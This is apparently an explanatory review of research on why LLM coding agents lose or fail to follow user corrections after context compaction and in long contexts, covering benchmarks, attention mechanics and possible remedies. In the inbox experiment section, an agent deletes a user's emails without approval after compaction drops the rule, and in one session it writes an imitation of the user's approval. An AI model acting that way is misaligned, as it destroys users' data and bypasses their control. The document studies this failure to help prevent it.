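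A summary of a long transcript leaves out most of it. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) tested how four open-weight models (models anyone can download) summarize histories of different lengths. As the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary only tripled, to about 3,000 tokens. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. When a model summarized the same history ten times, the summaries differed from each other, more so for longer histories. So whether a summary keeps a particular correction is partly luck. These were older models answering questions about documents, so the exact numbers may not apply to coding agents.

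The prompt that requests the summary also affects what survives. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's default prompt for developers, which requests anything that would help continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings". A rule such as "never use npm" doesn't clearly belong under any of these, and the agent can keep installing packages without knowing the rule. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, but need the rules only to continue it correctly. OpenCode's prompt explicitly requests constraints that should persist, yet models often left them out.

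Some corrections are visible outside the conversation. If a user had the agent rename a function, the agent will find the new name in the code after compaction. But if the user told the agent to leave the test files alone, nothing in those files shows the instruction.

### What comes back after compaction

Anthropic documents what Claude Code restores. The table draws on Anthropic's *Explore the context window* and Anthropic's later version of the same page.

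| Where the correction is | What happens after compaction |
|---|---|
| Chat message | It stays in the context only if the summary includes it |
| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Claude Code reloads it from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | It is missing until the agent reads a file in that subfolder again |
| Rule for certain file paths | It is missing until the agent reads a matching file again |
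| Auto memory, the notes Claude writes for itself | Claude Code reloads it from disk |
| Skill, a set of instructions for one kind of job | If the agent has used it, Claude Code reloads up to 5,000 tokens of it, and 25,000 tokens of skills in total |
| Hook | It still works, because it runs as code outside the context |
| The code itself | Claude Code rereads up to five files, starting with the most recently modified, but gives only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens |

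According to Anthropic, the summary covers the user's requests, technical concepts, files and code snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work. A correction could count as a request or an error, but the list has no separate item for rules about how the agent should work.

Auto memory can preserve a correction from the chat, but only if Claude saved a note of it. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to remember "always use pnpm, not npm". The user in the invented npm session stated the rule without asking Claude to remember it. Claude doesn't save a note in every session, so it may not have saved the rule.

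Codex may protect chat messages better. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, March 2026), an unofficial guide, reports that after compaction, Codex's context contains a summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the most recent user messages. Most user messages are short, so this could cover every correction in an ordinary session, unless the user pastes in long error logs. With OpenAI's own models, however, the summary is encrypted, so a user can't check whether it includes an older correction.

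### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues show most clearly that compaction can lead an agent to break a rule. They modeled their experiment on a February 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after compaction. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest which to delete, but not to act until told to. The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens and the harness compacted the context at 100,000, so the agent couldn't finish without compaction. A script told the agent to continue, with messages such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

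The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails after compaction in 30 of them. It deleted emails in 13 when the first message after compaction repeated the rule.

Wang and colleagues produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 compacted runs with five different messages. The summary still contained the rule in 25 sessions, so 5 of the 20 summaries had kept it. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Five summaries is a small sample, but the difference in deletion rates, together with the effect of repeating the rule, is good evidence that the missing rule caused most of the deletions.

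Repeating the rule didn't always work. In one session, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. Reminders may fail because they leave the rest of the summary unchanged. In a session that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration, the summary had lost the rule and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

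### How many rules survive a summary

Wang and colleagues also built ConPACT, a larger test of which rules survive compaction. They wrote 15 rules, such as "use metric, not imperial" and a ban on sending emails for the user, and added each rule to 150 long histories, 50 each from agents using tools, research tasks and ordinary chats. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. After compaction, they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the shortened context still stated the rule.

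On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the results varied widely.

| Method of compaction | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, a small model that deletes words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
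| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average is about 23% without the first two methods, which don't write a summary. GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50%, compared with 9% for the open-weight models that wrote summaries.

The Pi prompt comes from the harness of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and has a separate heading for constraints and preferences. GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly all the rules with this prompt, except in chats. Wang and colleagues made each chat history by joining separate conversations, about 128 for 100,000 tokens, so the model may have assumed that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied.

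ConPACT also includes 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, each with a record of a coding agent's work on the issue. No method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints, although Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4-mini on them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes restate a constraint while they work.

Several things affected a rule's chances:

- **Length of the history.** In tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%, and it fell as the histories got longer. The summaries stayed about the same length, which fits what Cim and colleagues found.
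- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of rules survived in tool-use histories if they were in the first user message, 57% if they were in the middle one and 80% if they were in the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because the request for a summary comes at the end, and models follow instructions better when they are close to the request. Cutting the history to 50,000 tokens supports this explanation, since it raised survival from 36% to 59% for the first message but only from 80% to 81% for the last.
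- **Wording.** With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt, 9.1% of plainly worded rules survived in tool-use histories. Starting the rule with "This is an important constraint" raised this to 22.0%, starting it with "For the rest of this session" raised it to 18.5%, and using both raised it to 24.1%.
- **Repetition.** Stating a rule up to about ten times helped a lot, but there was little further gain after 30.
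- **Type of rule.** Rules about how to reach an answer, such as always searching the web first, survived least often. Preferences between equally good options tended to do better, but even gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept only 36% of them.

Users usually make corrections partway through a session, but most of the table's results come from rules in the first message. Because of the effect of position, those results may underestimate how likely a correction is to survive the next compaction.

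### What happens in real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues studied 44 sessions from SWE-chat in which Claude Code had compacted the context at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, then checked whether the next summary included each one. The summaries had dropped 19% of them. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, put the loss at 24.5%.

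| Type of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a particular file | 36.8% |

Corrections such as "don't commit yet" and "leave the test files as they are" belong to the two types that summaries dropped most often. The samples are small, though. Summaries dropped 14 of the 39 process instructions, so the true rate for that type could easily be between about 23% and 52%.

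There are several reasons why ConPACT's average of 17% kept is so far below the 81% kept in these sessions. One is that Claude Code wrote the summaries in SWE-chat, whereas most of the methods in ConPACT used smaller open-weight models or no summary at all.

The rules and histories also differed. Wang and colleagues inserted most of their rules into unrelated material, usually once and at the beginning. Users in SWE-chat wrote rules about the work in progress, so those rules were more likely to come up again later in the session.

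Salle and colleagues also counted feature requirements as constraints, whereas ConPACT leaves out the main goal of the task. Feature requirements made up more than a third of Salle and colleagues' constraints and rarely disappeared. Without them, the 81% falls to about 74%.

The judging standards also differed. For ConPACT, the summary had to state the rule as an instruction, and the judge's prompt included the warning that "vague thematic similarity is not enough". For the SWE-chat sessions, the summary only had to clearly imply the constraint.

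The model and prompt probably explain most of the gap. The open-weight models did poorly even on constraints from real coding work, and GPT-5.4-mini did very well on artificial ones when the prompt had a heading for them. Users of leading commercial agents will probably get results closer to those from SWE-chat, but even strong models sometimes lose most of their rules.

### Losses over repeated compactions

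Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a working program and its documentation and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The first message requires an original implementation and forbids copying the original program or using the internet. After compaction, the agent knows these rules only if they are in the summary.

| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average | Summaries missing all three |
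|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 of 3 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 of 3 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 of 3 | 0% |

Salle and colleagues also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it rarely filled its context enough to trigger compaction. Opus 4.6 did much better than GPT-5.3-Codex, and they say this may be because newer models write better summaries. More models have been released since, including Anthropic's Fable series, so the losses may now be smaller.

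On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Some of this increase comes from rules that stayed lost once a summary dropped them, but some probably comes from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex lost the most rules, and it also produced more of the later summaries because it compacted most often. At the lowest threshold, it compacted about 28 times per run, compared with 5 for Opus 4.6.

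Such losses could build up quickly. In the SWE-chat sessions, a process instruction seems to have about a 64% chance of surviving one compaction. If that chance stays the same and compactions are independent, the probability of surviving *n* compactions is 0.64ⁿ, which is 41% for two, 26% for three and 11% for five.

Real losses are unlikely to be independent. On ProgramBench, each rule had about a 69% chance of surviving the first compaction. At that rate, an average of 2.9 of the three rules would have been missing by the tenth compaction, but the actual average was 1.93. One explanation is that some rules and some models are more robust than others, so a rule that has survived once is more likely than average to survive again. A model can also copy a rule from the old summary if it is clearly labeled there. However, the old summary is near the start of the new context, which was the worst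 position for a rule in ConPACT. The 26% figure for three compactions is only a rough guide and is probably too low.

Raising the threshold makes compaction rarer. At 380,000 tokens, the models averaged two or fewer compactions per run. But each summary then has to cover a longer history, and ConPACT suggests that this makes a rule less likely to survive. Wang and colleagues note that they didn't test which effect is stronger over a whole session.

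### Do agents break the rules they lose?

The evidence from coding agents is weaker than the evidence from the inbox experiment. Among the constraints that came up again later in the SWE-chat sessions, the agent broke 7 of the 24 dropped from the summary (29%) and 26 of the 137 kept in it (19%). Salle and colleagues point out that this difference could easily be due to chance.

On ProgramBench, each rule was checked after each compaction, excluding runs that had already broken a rule before the first one. The agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it, a difference that could also be due to chance. On the two main tasks, Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of those it did so before any compaction, so compaction clearly wasn't its main problem.

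Agents often follow a rule even after it is gone from their context. LLMLingua-2 kept under 1% of the real coding constraints in ConPACT, but when Wang and colleagues then gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between following and breaking each constraint, the model chose to follow it 80% of the time. Many constraints require what a sensible agent would do anyway. The inbox experiment was different because the agent was already sorting emails for deletion, so deleting them was the obvious next step.

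Corrections are probably more like the inbox rule than like the average constraint. A user corrects an agent after it has done the wrong thing unprompted, so the agent is more likely to do it again if the correction is lost. The SWE-chat figures cover all kinds of constraints, so they may understate the risk for corrections, but neither paper tests corrections separately.

### Ways to keep a correction through compaction

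The most successful remedy in these experiments was to store the rules outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and add any lasting rule to a register. At each compaction, the harness put the whole register after the summary. The register kept 90.3% to 95.1% of the rules, depending on the kind of history. Compliance on the two-choice questions rose from about 54%, close to chance, to between 93.4% and 96.3%.

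Those results may not carry over to corrections. The small model is instructed to ignore "one-off corrections" and instructions for the current task, and to record a rule only if it would clearly still apply after a change of subject. It would probably record "Use pnpm in this project, never npm" but not "put the date fix back". The register also misses anything the user didn't type, such as a manual edit. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the model adds rules but doesn't remove them, so a ban could stay in the register after the user had lifted it.

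A register for corrections would need a broader prompt and a way to delete entries. Developers could add this register without retraining the model, since Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to supply their own summarizer and rewrite the history.

Changing the summary prompt is easier but less effective. Wang and colleagues modified Anthropic's prompt to request that every lasting user constraint be preserved, and tried it on the chat histories. Survival rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3. In Claude Code, a user can do something similar by typing `/compact` followed by what the summary should focus on.

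Users can also restate a correction themselves shortly before compaction, as the effect of position suggests, and again immediately afterwards, as the inbox experiment suggests. Anthropic recommends adding corrections that have to last to CLAUDE.md, and the file in the project's main folder is the safest place for them.

Saving the full transcript to disk doesn't seem to help agents much with their tasks. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the file, task scores didn't improve, and on one benchmark GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't report whether the agents recovered any lost rules, and an agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to search for it.

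Summarizing the history in smaller pieces may preserve more user rules. Cim and colleagues divide the history into blocks, summarize the blocks in parallel and join the results. They did this to make compaction faster and the summary's length more predictable, and didn't test whether user rules survive. The high survival rate in short ConPACT histories suggests that testing this would be worthwhile.

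Another approach is to train the model to work with summaries. Jiang and colleagues compare what a model is likely to write after reading a summary with what the same model is likely to write after reading the full history. For each token *j* the agent writes after compaction, they measure the difference between two probability distributions:

D = Σⱼ KL( π(· | summary, earlier tokens) ‖ π(· | full history, earlier tokens) )

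Here π is the model's distribution over the next token and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Training rewards summaries that lead to a small D and teaches the model to match its later actions to those it would take with the full history.

Compared with training on task success alone, this raised Qwen3.5-4B's scores from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark, and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Jiang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent followed user rules, and their harness always keeps the original task instruction. Their method also measures D only until the next compaction. If the agent had no packages to install before then, training would do little to make it keep a rule about npm. And if the model would have ignored a correction even with the full history, this part of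 the training would train it to ignore the correction after compaction too.

None of these remedies guarantees that the agent will follow a rule that survives summarization. When Wang and colleagues kept the full history, including the rule, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant answer only 59% to 71% of the time. It did so at least 93% of the time when the rule came directly after a short summary.

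## Corrections still in the context but not followed

Agents also fail to follow corrections that are still in their context, just as gpt-oss-120b often chose to break rules when Wang and colleagues kept the full history. A common explanation is that the model "stopped paying attention", which can mean that the correction is too far back or badly placed, that the context is too long, or that too many other instructions compete with the correction.

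### What attention does

When a model produces a token, attention determines how much it draws on each token in its context. The model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, for the current position, and a key, *k*, and a value, *v*, for every token it can read. The weight of token *i* is

wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where *d* is the number of entries in each key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the values. It does this many times in parallel and again in each layer, so no single number measures how much attention a correction gets.

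Because attention weights add up to 1, extra text can dilute them. Suppose a correction were a single token whose exponential term was 1,000 times as large as any other token's. It would get half the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 1% among 100,000. Training can lead a model to score relevant tokens much higher than that, so dilution is not inevitable.

### Position and distance

The concern about position goes back to *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents. Accuracy was highest when the document containing the answer came first or last. Those models are long out of date, and looking up one answer is different from applying a rule whenever it becomes relevant.

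*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a test with 1,650 Claude Code sessions. In most of them, CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`, which it never did without the rule. Compliance was between 62% and 68% at each of five positions in a 250-line file, and the rule's position had no detectable effect. The study could have missed differences of less than about six percentage points, and 250 lines is a small part of a long context.

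Larger changes in where an instruction appears seem to affect compliance more. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compared compliance with the same instruction when it was placed in the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's description, and when it was repeated. Compliance ranged from 26% in the tool's description to 65% with repetition. However, the instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position.

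Distance is the amount of text between the correction and the current step. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) inserted zero, four or eight harmless turns between a system instruction and a conflicting user message. More turns generally led to more violations, but they also lengthened the whole context.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) better separated the effect of how far back a rule was given from the effect of conversation length, using simulated 50-turn chats with 11 models. When one rule from the first turn applied throughout, average accuracy fell by 26% by the last turn. When a new rule replaced the old one every ten turns, accuracy returned to its initial level at each replacement, even at turn 41, and then fell again. The models could therefore still follow a new rule late in a long conversation. But accuracy fell faster after each replacement than after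 the first rule, which suggests that the earlier text had some effect.

Evidence from coding agents fits the distance explanation less well. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 100 multi-turn coding tasks. Over successive turns, compliance declined less for rules in files such as CLAUDE.md than for rules in user messages. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of the session, so its text is usually the furthest from the current turn. However, the rules in the files may have been easier to follow.

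McMillan found that compliance also fell within a session. The odds dropped by an average of 5.6% with each further function, but the decline was very uneven. When the agent built an analytics dashboard, 98% of the functions in component files had the comment if they were among the first three in the session, compared with 14% from the sixteenth on. In page and layout files, compliance stayed high throughout. If distance from the instruction were the only cause, compliance would have fallen in both groups of files. McMillan noticed the decline only during the analysis, so the finding needs replication.

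### Sheer length

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separated the effect of context length from that of distance by placing the evidence immediately before the question and adding irrelevant text elsewhere. Accuracy still fell, even when the irrelevant text was only whitespace. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Slipstream* that the losses in that research ranged from 13.9% to 85%. The experiments measured whether models could use evidence to answer questions, so the size of the effect on corrections could be quite different.

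In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents missed explicit constraints more often as their contexts grew. One agent had to add results to a spreadsheet without changing its column names. It didn't open the file and used different names. It may have disregarded the instruction, but it also lacked the information it needed to comply.

### Competition from other instructions

Each extra rule lowers the chance that a model follows all of them, even if the rules don't interfere with each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed six code-style rules given one at a time. It always included the license notice but got the length of variable names right only 79% of the time. Multiplying the six rates gives a 68% chance of following every rule. Only a rate below 68% when all six are given together would be evidence that the rules interfere with each other.

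*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring each use of a rule separately. Each rule is to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checks every replacement. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 rules with 95% of replacements correct, or about 18 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. Newer models can probably handle more, but the experiment shows that adding rules makes a model worse at following each one.

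McMillan found that, for instruction files of ordinary size, length made no detectable difference to whether a rule was followed. Compliance was 60% with a 25-line file and 64% with a 500-line file. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule made no detectable difference either.

Users usually give corrections one at a time, which may make them harder to follow. In Canaverde and colleagues' chats, models did worse with three rules added one by one than with three given together at the start. The added rules were more recent, so how far back they were in the context can't explain the difference.

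A correction may also be harder to follow because of what it replaces. Wen and colleagues found that agents followed revised rules less often than completely new ones, and they suspect that the old versions interfered. The recovery after each replacement in *SEQUOR* doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the new rules there were chosen at random and often had little to do with the old ones. Most corrections are more like Wen and colleagues' revisions, because they change something the agent has already done.

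*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that models increasingly broke prohibitions as conversations grew, but kept performing required actions. The proposed reason is that performing a required action leaves an example in the transcript, while obeying a prohibition leaves none. By contrast, Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal in which a demanding second task barely affected compliance with prohibitions. An agent may therefore be more likely to break a rule like "never use npm" in a long conversation than under a heavy workload.

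### How an agent undoes an accepted fix

An agent can undo a fix by working from an old copy of a file. Suppose a file calculates the total for an order.

| Version | Origin | Total | Currency | In the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the file at turn 3 | `total = price * quantity` | $ | The whole file |
| 2 | The user asks for rounding, and the agent adds it at turn 7 | `total = round(price * quantity, 2)` | $ | Only the changed line |
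| 3 | The user changes the currency by hand at turn 12 | `total = round(price * quantity, 2)` | € | Nothing, or a note from the harness |

At turn 20, the user asks for a discount. If the agent edits only the lines that the discount affects, the user's euro sign stays and the rounding probably does too. If it rewrites the whole file, it should start from version 3, but the only complete copy in the transcript is version 1. Copying that version brings back the unrounded total and the dollar sign. If the agent also applies its own edit from turn 7, it keeps the rounding but still overwrites the euro sign.

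To reconstruct the file from the transcript, the agent has to work out the latest version of every line. Kutomanov describes a similar task by Wang and Sun, in which models read a stream of updates to named values and reported the latest value for each name. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier updates grew. With the length of the text held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to under 5% with 46. A coding agent has the easier option of reading the file again.

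A harness can enforce this by blocking overwrites of any file that has changed since the agent last read or wrote it. That would protect the euro sign, but not the rounding if the user had made no manual edit, because the agent itself would have made the last change. Requiring a fresh read before every full rewrite covers both cases, although the agent could still copy from the older version. Tools that replace one exact passage with another also help. An edit that searches for `total = price * quantity` fails once the line includes rounding, and the error shows the agent that its copy is out of date.

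No one appears to have published a measurement of how often old copies cause reverted fixes. The closest evidence is from *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had agents work on the same code for 5 to 15 rounds of changing requirements. After each round, tests checked every requirement that still applied. Regressions, in which a new edit broke something that had worked, made up 18.2% of the strongest agents' failures in advanced rounds. Missed requirements were much more common overall.

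If agents started from a correct reference version of the code, they could pass 57% of the rounds they had received no credit for. For rounds that corrected earlier behavior, the figure was 73.5%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the state of the agents' own code, not just the latest request.

In a single session, the other changes in the file can help identify the cause. If the dollar sign returns along with the unrounded total, the agent probably copied version 1, since neither change is related to a discount. If only the rounding disappears, the agent more likely rewrote that line.

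### Testing the attention explanation

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* by changing how a model calculates attention. Their method calculates attention to the instruction separately from attention to the rest of the conversation, then gives the instruction 60% of the combined result, however long the conversation is.

Researchers filled conversations with replies that followed a rule, inserted one that broke it, and scored the model's answer five turns later. Gemma2 27B followed the rule 74% of the time in 10-turn conversations but 32% in 50-turn ones. With a modified attention mechanism, it followed the rule 84% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 81% in 50-turn ones. The 50-turn conversations averaged under 5,000 tokens, far fewer than a typical coding session.

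This is good evidence that too little attention to the rule caused many of that model's lapses, though some may have come from copying the inserted violation. A reminder after each violation worked nearly as well, with 76% compliance at 50 turns. In the smaller Gemma 7B, the modified attention reduced average compliance from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often avoided answering.

Dilution can't explain every loss, however. In another experiment, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* masked the irrelevant text so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, even though the only difference from the short version was how far the evidence was from the question.

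A model can also find the right instruction and still not follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* examined the reasoning models wrote before answering. With longer contexts, Gemma-4-31B more often failed to identify the relevant instruction. Other models identified it on some tasks but applied it wrongly or gave an answer that didn't match their own decision. More attention to the instruction's text might not help when the model has already identified the instruction.

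Models sometimes fail to recognize that a rule applies. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests this with requests for which the obvious answer would conflict with something the user said earlier. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. The request doesn't mention jazz, so the model has to infer that the preference is relevant.

Agents can also fail to follow a correction that is short and recent. In *Context Loss and How to Prevent It*, Pant describes asking Claude to use async/await, a way of writing code that waits for slow operations. After a compaction, Claude added the convention to CLAUDE.md at Pant's request, then used a different style, `.then()` chains, in the remaining files. Pant blames the compaction, but Claude wrote the rule down after it, so the lapse isn't well explained by the correction being lost in the summary or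 being far back in the context. An agent can even break a correction right after agreeing to it.

What the model attended to can't be determined from the agent's behavior alone. When the agent in the invented session runs `npm install` at turn 40, the model may have given the pnpm rule very little weight, or it may have given the rule plenty of weight but given something else more.

Replaying the session under controlled conditions could separate distance from competition. The table shows four versions of the context just before turn 40.

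| Text after the correction | Other active rules | If distance is the cause | If competition is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 2 | Few lapses | Few lapses |
| 50,000 tokens | 2 | Many lapses | Few lapses |
| 5,000 tokens | 20 | Few lapses | Many lapses |
| 50,000 tokens | 20 | Many lapses | Many lapses |

Unrelated text before the correction should keep the total length the same in all four versions. The other rules should come before the correction too, so they don't add to the distance. The agent's earlier installs should be identical, and only the pnpm rule should count toward the score. Each version needs many runs, because a single lapse could be chance. Testing more distances would help distinguish the effect of distance from that of position. As the correction moves closer to the start of the context, lapses should keep increasing if distance is the cause, but eventually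 decrease if the problem is being in the middle.

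## Rejected code and failed commands copied from the transcript

A transcript that contains a correction usually also contains the mistake, and that text can make the model more likely to repeat it. Language models tend to continue patterns already in their context, including bad ones. After turn 6 of the invented npm session, the context contains one sentence against npm and one example of the agent running `npm install`.

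Agents repeat mistakes partly because models copy from their context. Some of a model's parallel attention computations, known as induction heads, find where the current text appeared earlier in the context and raise the probability of whatever came next there. If the model has just written `npm`, and `install` followed the last `npm`, these heads raise the probability of `install`. An agent needs this ability to reproduce function names and file paths exactly, but it also makes the agent more likely to repeat lines the user has rejected.

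### How much likelier a recorded failure becomes

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured the effect in six small models. Each test item stops an agent just before a call that will fail, such as `find_contacts` when the tool's name is `find_contact`. Gumaan made these calls by altering correct ones, so every model faced the same mistakes. The measure is the corrective gain:

G = log P(failed call | context before the attempt) − log P(failed call | context with the failure recorded)

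Recording a failed call and its error message, which is meant to reduce repeats, made all six models more likely to repeat the call. The gain, which is positive when recording makes a repeat less likely, was negative on at least 90% of items for each model. It averaged −17.38 nats (natural-log units) for a whole call, or −1.03 nats per token.

A difference in nats becomes a factor when *e* is raised to that power. Since e^1.03 is about 2.8, Gumaan describes the effect as a factor of 2.8 in the odds of each token. Strictly, the factor applies to the probability, which is nearly the same as the odds when it is low. If `npm install react` is four tokens long and the model had a 0.1% chance of writing it, multiplying by 2.8 four times raises that chance by a factor of about 61, to about 6%. The factor must be smaller for commands that were already likely, because 61 times 5% is more than 100%.

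Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. On average across the models, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. With greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, exact repeats rose from 0% to 19% of items.

| Model | Parameters | Share before | Share after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
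| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Almost all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. The other three models also became more likely to repeat the failed call, but it usually did not become their most likely output.

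None of these models has more than 1.7 billion parameters, so they are far smaller than the models people normally use for coding agents. Within SmolLM2, the only family tested at several sizes, the effect shrank as the models grew. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out.

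### The text of the mistake and the message that it failed

Recording a failed call adds two things to the context: the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate them, Gumaan also recorded each call with a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. The total change is then the sum of two parts:

−G = Δtext + Δfailed

Δtext is the change in the call's log-probability when the call and a neutral reply are added to the transcript. Δfailed is the further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply. On the tool calls, Δtext was about 14.5 nats, or 83% of the total.

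Δfailed was about 2.8 nats, so the error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and its arguments again. In a second set of tests, three of the models repaired short Python functions and received Python's own error messages. These messages made a repeat slightly less likely, but the text of the failed code had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

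Better error messages hardly helped. Naming the argument the model should have used made no detectable difference. Extra copies of the failed call had an effect. An error message that quoted the call added 0.71 nats, and a second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats.

The correct call also became more likely, as it should if copying favors every similar call. But it gained only 4.30 nats, so the gap between the two calls still moved by about 13 nats in favor of the mistake.

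### Wrong drafts and larger models

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on whole solutions instead of single calls. They gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong draft solution, and told them to check the draft before writing their own. The eight tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The researchers kept only the harder problems, which strong open-weight models solved on some attempts and failed on others.

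Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with solving the same problems from scratch, and some smaller models lost more than 30. The strongest models lost much less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any task and Gemini 3 Pro at most 4. However, Cheng and colleagues tested those two only on competition mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems per contest.

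The models' new solutions also resembled the drafts. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The distance between two attempts is the number of changes needed to turn one's tree of operations into the other's. With 1, 3, 5 and 8, a wrong draft might be (5 − 1) × (8 − 3), which makes 20. (5 − 1) × (8 + 3) is only one change away, but it makes 44. A correct answer, 8 × (5 + 1 − 3), has a different structure. Models that had read a wrong draft wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch. A coding agent that did the same might change a few lines of a rejected design when the design itself is the problem.

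Cheng and colleagues then repeatedly told six of the models that the draft was incorrect and that they must not copy its answer. The table shows the results for code reasoning, the task closest to an agent's work.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.2% | 81.0% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.3% | 42.4% | 48.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 77.1% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
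| Nemotron-7B | 43.6% | 35.3% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.8% | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5% | 40.1% | 51.6% |

With the label, five of the six models recovered roughly a third to two-thirds of what they had lost, whereas the error messages in Gumaan's tool-call tests didn't help. But GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label on competition mathematics, falling from 55.3% to 34.1% on one contest. Some models also did badly after working out for themselves that the draft was wrong.

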